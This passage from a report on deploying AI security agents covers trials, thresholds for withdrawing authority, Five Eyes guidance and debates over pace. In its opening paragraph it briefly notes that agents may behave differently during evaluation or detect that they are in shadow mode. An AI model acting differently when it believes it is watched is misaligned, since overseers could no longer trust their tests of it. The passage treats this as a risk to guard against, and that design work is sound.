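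A model update also weakens the inference, since the 300 actions came from the old version. The company should compare the two versions on past cases, repeat the planted attacks, and return to shadow mode for any action where a mistake would do serious damage. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Shadow mode on live alerts is less obviously a test than a set of old cases, but the agent may still detect that its actions are never carried out.

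### When to reduce authority

The company should decide in advance what will cost an agent some of its authority, because the people who run it may be reluctant to admit that it has got worse. Some events should have an immediate effect:

- The agent acts on a system outside its permitted list.
- It misses a planted attack that it caught before.
- An important source of logs stops working.
- Nobody is available to reverse its actions.
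- Its model, instructions or tools change.

The last three aren't the agent's fault, but they remove the conditions under which it earned its authority.

For ordinary errors, the company needs a threshold that allows for chance. Suppose an agent isolates 100 laptops a week and staff normally reverse two of the isolations. Chance alone would produce six or more reversals in a week about once a year, so six is a reasonable point at which to require approval again while someone investigates. If reversals fall, someone should check that staff haven't stopped reviewing the isolations.

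An organisation can reduce an agent's authority selectively. An agent that isolates the wrong laptops might lose the power to isolate devices but continue to investigate alerts. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest giving each agent a trust score that falls when it behaves abnormally. A score could make the response faster, but a single score may not show which kind of action went wrong.

Taking authority away from an agent also creates work. If the agent had been handling 300 alerts a day, staff must take over those alerts, perhaps during an attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing how defence continues when an AI tool fails. The agent should regain its authority only after staff have found the cause of the problem and the agent has passed the relevant stage again.

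### Two government positions on pace

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On 22 June, the heads of the same six Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They wrote that attackers already use AI and that "Defenders must do the same", and they expected the change to take months, not years.

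The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The June statement urges organisations to integrate "AI tools" into security operations and does not mention agents, so a company could follow it by using software that only detects and advises. The statement also puts basic measures first, such as faster patching and fewer exposed systems. The May guidance ends by recommending that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally, which allows for wider use later.

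The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on cyber defence, also from May, connects the two. It would let AI run several response playbooks at once during an attack, while people keep control of high-impact decisions. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) shows that Canada, New Zealand and the UK joined Australia in issuing it in August. No US agency is listed as an author, but that alone does not show that the US disagrees.

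A strict reading of the May guidance would still rule out much of what the agencies encouraged in June, because agents see sensitive material even when they change nothing. An agent that triages alerts reads employees' emails and sign-in records, and one that scans code sees unpatched flaws. The Australian guidance also requires human approval for any "high impact or state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so an agent could do this alone only if approving that type of action in advance counts as human approval. It probably does, since the same list permits preapproved actions.

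The agencies' later advice suggests that they expect defenders to depend on AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026), agencies from the five countries recommended in October that organisations prioritise cyber defence and incident response when allocating AI capacity. They also told operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready.

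### The case for moving quickly

Brockman argues that every company has old weaknesses that AI will soon help attackers find, so a company that waits leaves itself exposed. He points to the Hugging Face break-in and to freely downloadable models whose hacking abilities are only a few months behind those of the best models.

Brockman also had an agent examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, partly by moving the site to a different host. This shows how quick a first scan can be, but Brockman concedes that many of the problems were probably not exploitable on their own. A mistake on a simple personal site would also have harmed almost nobody, so the example is not evidence that an agent should move a bank's website.

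Evidence of the threat grew during the autumn. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate of patches. By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). These frameworks coordinate AI agents to attack networks, and some can go from first access to data theft in minutes. CISA's wording gives no count, so the size of the increase is unclear.

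Not all of the attacks call for a defensive agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the frameworks mostly exploit easy targets, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems. The NCSC expects agentic defence to become the best answer eventually, but recommends basic security for now because agent programmes need time to mature. Brockman is right that delay is dangerous, but much of the urgent work is changing passwords and closing exposed services.

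Chismon also argues that defenders cannot simply copy attackers' pace. An attacker's agent usually gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm. A defender's agent often lacks that signal and works on the live systems it is supposed to protect, where a bad patch can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders* that attackers have constraints too, since a careless agent could expose them to arrest. He would speed up defence by approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways to undo them.

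### The reply from SimSpace's side

The SC Media commentary *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats* presents the view of SimSpace, which sells simulated environments for testing security teams and agents. It argues that putting untested agents into production risks disaster, and that giving them access to code and infrastructure settings can create new weaknesses.

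Both sides would profit if companies followed their advice. Brockman recommends OpenAI's products by name, though he acknowledges that competitors exist, and SimSpace recommends more of the testing it sells. In the commentary, Flavio Villanustre, security chief at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, mostly agrees with Brockman's recommendations but objects that OpenAI helped create the problem and now seems to want users to pay it more for protection.

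The commentary's main evidence is a gap between confidence and performance. Almost 80% of security leaders reported high confidence, while security teams had readiness scores of "just 30%". The SimSpace report does not support that comparison:

- The 30% is a low-end score from teams' early exercises, not an average. SimSpace puts early-stage teams at 25–50% and mature teams at 60–80% or more.
- The confidence figure comes from the 93 leaders surveyed, most of them at large companies, while the scores come from SimSpace's customers. They may not be the same organisations.
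- The score measures how much of a simulated attack people, tools and agents together detected, investigated and acted on correctly. It cannot show how well the agents performed.

SimSpace also publishes a curve fitted to teams' scores, in which *x* is the number of the exercise:

Score = 0.1434 × ln(*x*) + 0.4761

This gives about 48% for the first exercise and 73% for the sixth. A typical new team would therefore score well above 30%, but low enough to justify practice. Teams that practise more may also differ in other ways, such as having larger budgets, so the exercises may not have caused all of the improvement.

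Even a true average of 30% would not settle the dispute, because it would mean that many teams respond badly to attacks, which is a reason both to test agents carefully and to want their help. A more relevant finding is that a team's performance initially drops by about 10–20% when it adopts a new tool. SimSpace does not report how many teams this finding covers or separate agents from other tools. If the drop is real, a company should avoid introducing an agent during its busiest season and should not abandon the trial after one bad week.

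The commentary also leaves out Brockman's cautious sequence for triage, which starts by giving agents read-only access and leaving decisions to people. Its criticism of Brockman's advice to start with the highest-priority systems is stronger. That advice is sensible for scanning a copy of the code, because scanning is most useful for the most exposed systems, but an agent that changes live systems is safer to introduce where a mistake would do the least harm. A company can do both by having one agent scan its payment code in a sandbox while another practises isolating spare laptops.

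### Organisations with few staff

A small company may never collect enough actions for a convincing trial. If its agent isolates two laptops a week, reaching 300 isolations would take nearly three years, and the model would probably change several times before then. The company has to rely more on planted tests and on limiting the damage any one mistake can do.

A company with one developer can still benefit from scanning. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that good harnesses let mid-tier models achieve results comparable to those of the best models, and it lists several free, open-source harnesses. It adds that defenders gain an advantage only if they can verify and fix the vulnerabilities that agents find. Such a company might therefore scan a single internet-facing program and deal with the most serious findings before scanning anything else.

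For handling alerts, a managed security service is often more realistic than an in-house agent. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos tells PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than 50% of cases in its service. Sophos manages detection and response for more than 60,000 customers, so it can learn from far more cases than one small company could. The 50% figure doesn't measure how often the system is right, and an average across Sophos's customers may not apply to one with unusual software.

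The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests asking suppliers for evidence from real operations, including detection times, false positives and missed threats. A small customer should also ask which actions the service may take without calling anyone, and how to reverse them at night.

PCQuest's article recommends reviewing autonomous decisions especially closely for the first 90 to 180 days. A small company could ask to see 10 randomly chosen closed cases a week, which would take under two hours to check at ten minutes each. After 26 weeks it would have checked 260 cases. If none was wrongly closed, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrongly closed cases would be about 1.2%.

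Some improvements need no trial. Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, quoted by Help Net Security, recommends removing every service, plug-in and long-lived password that the business cannot justify. A small company that switches off an unused remote-access service has one fewer system to scan and one fewer source of alerts.
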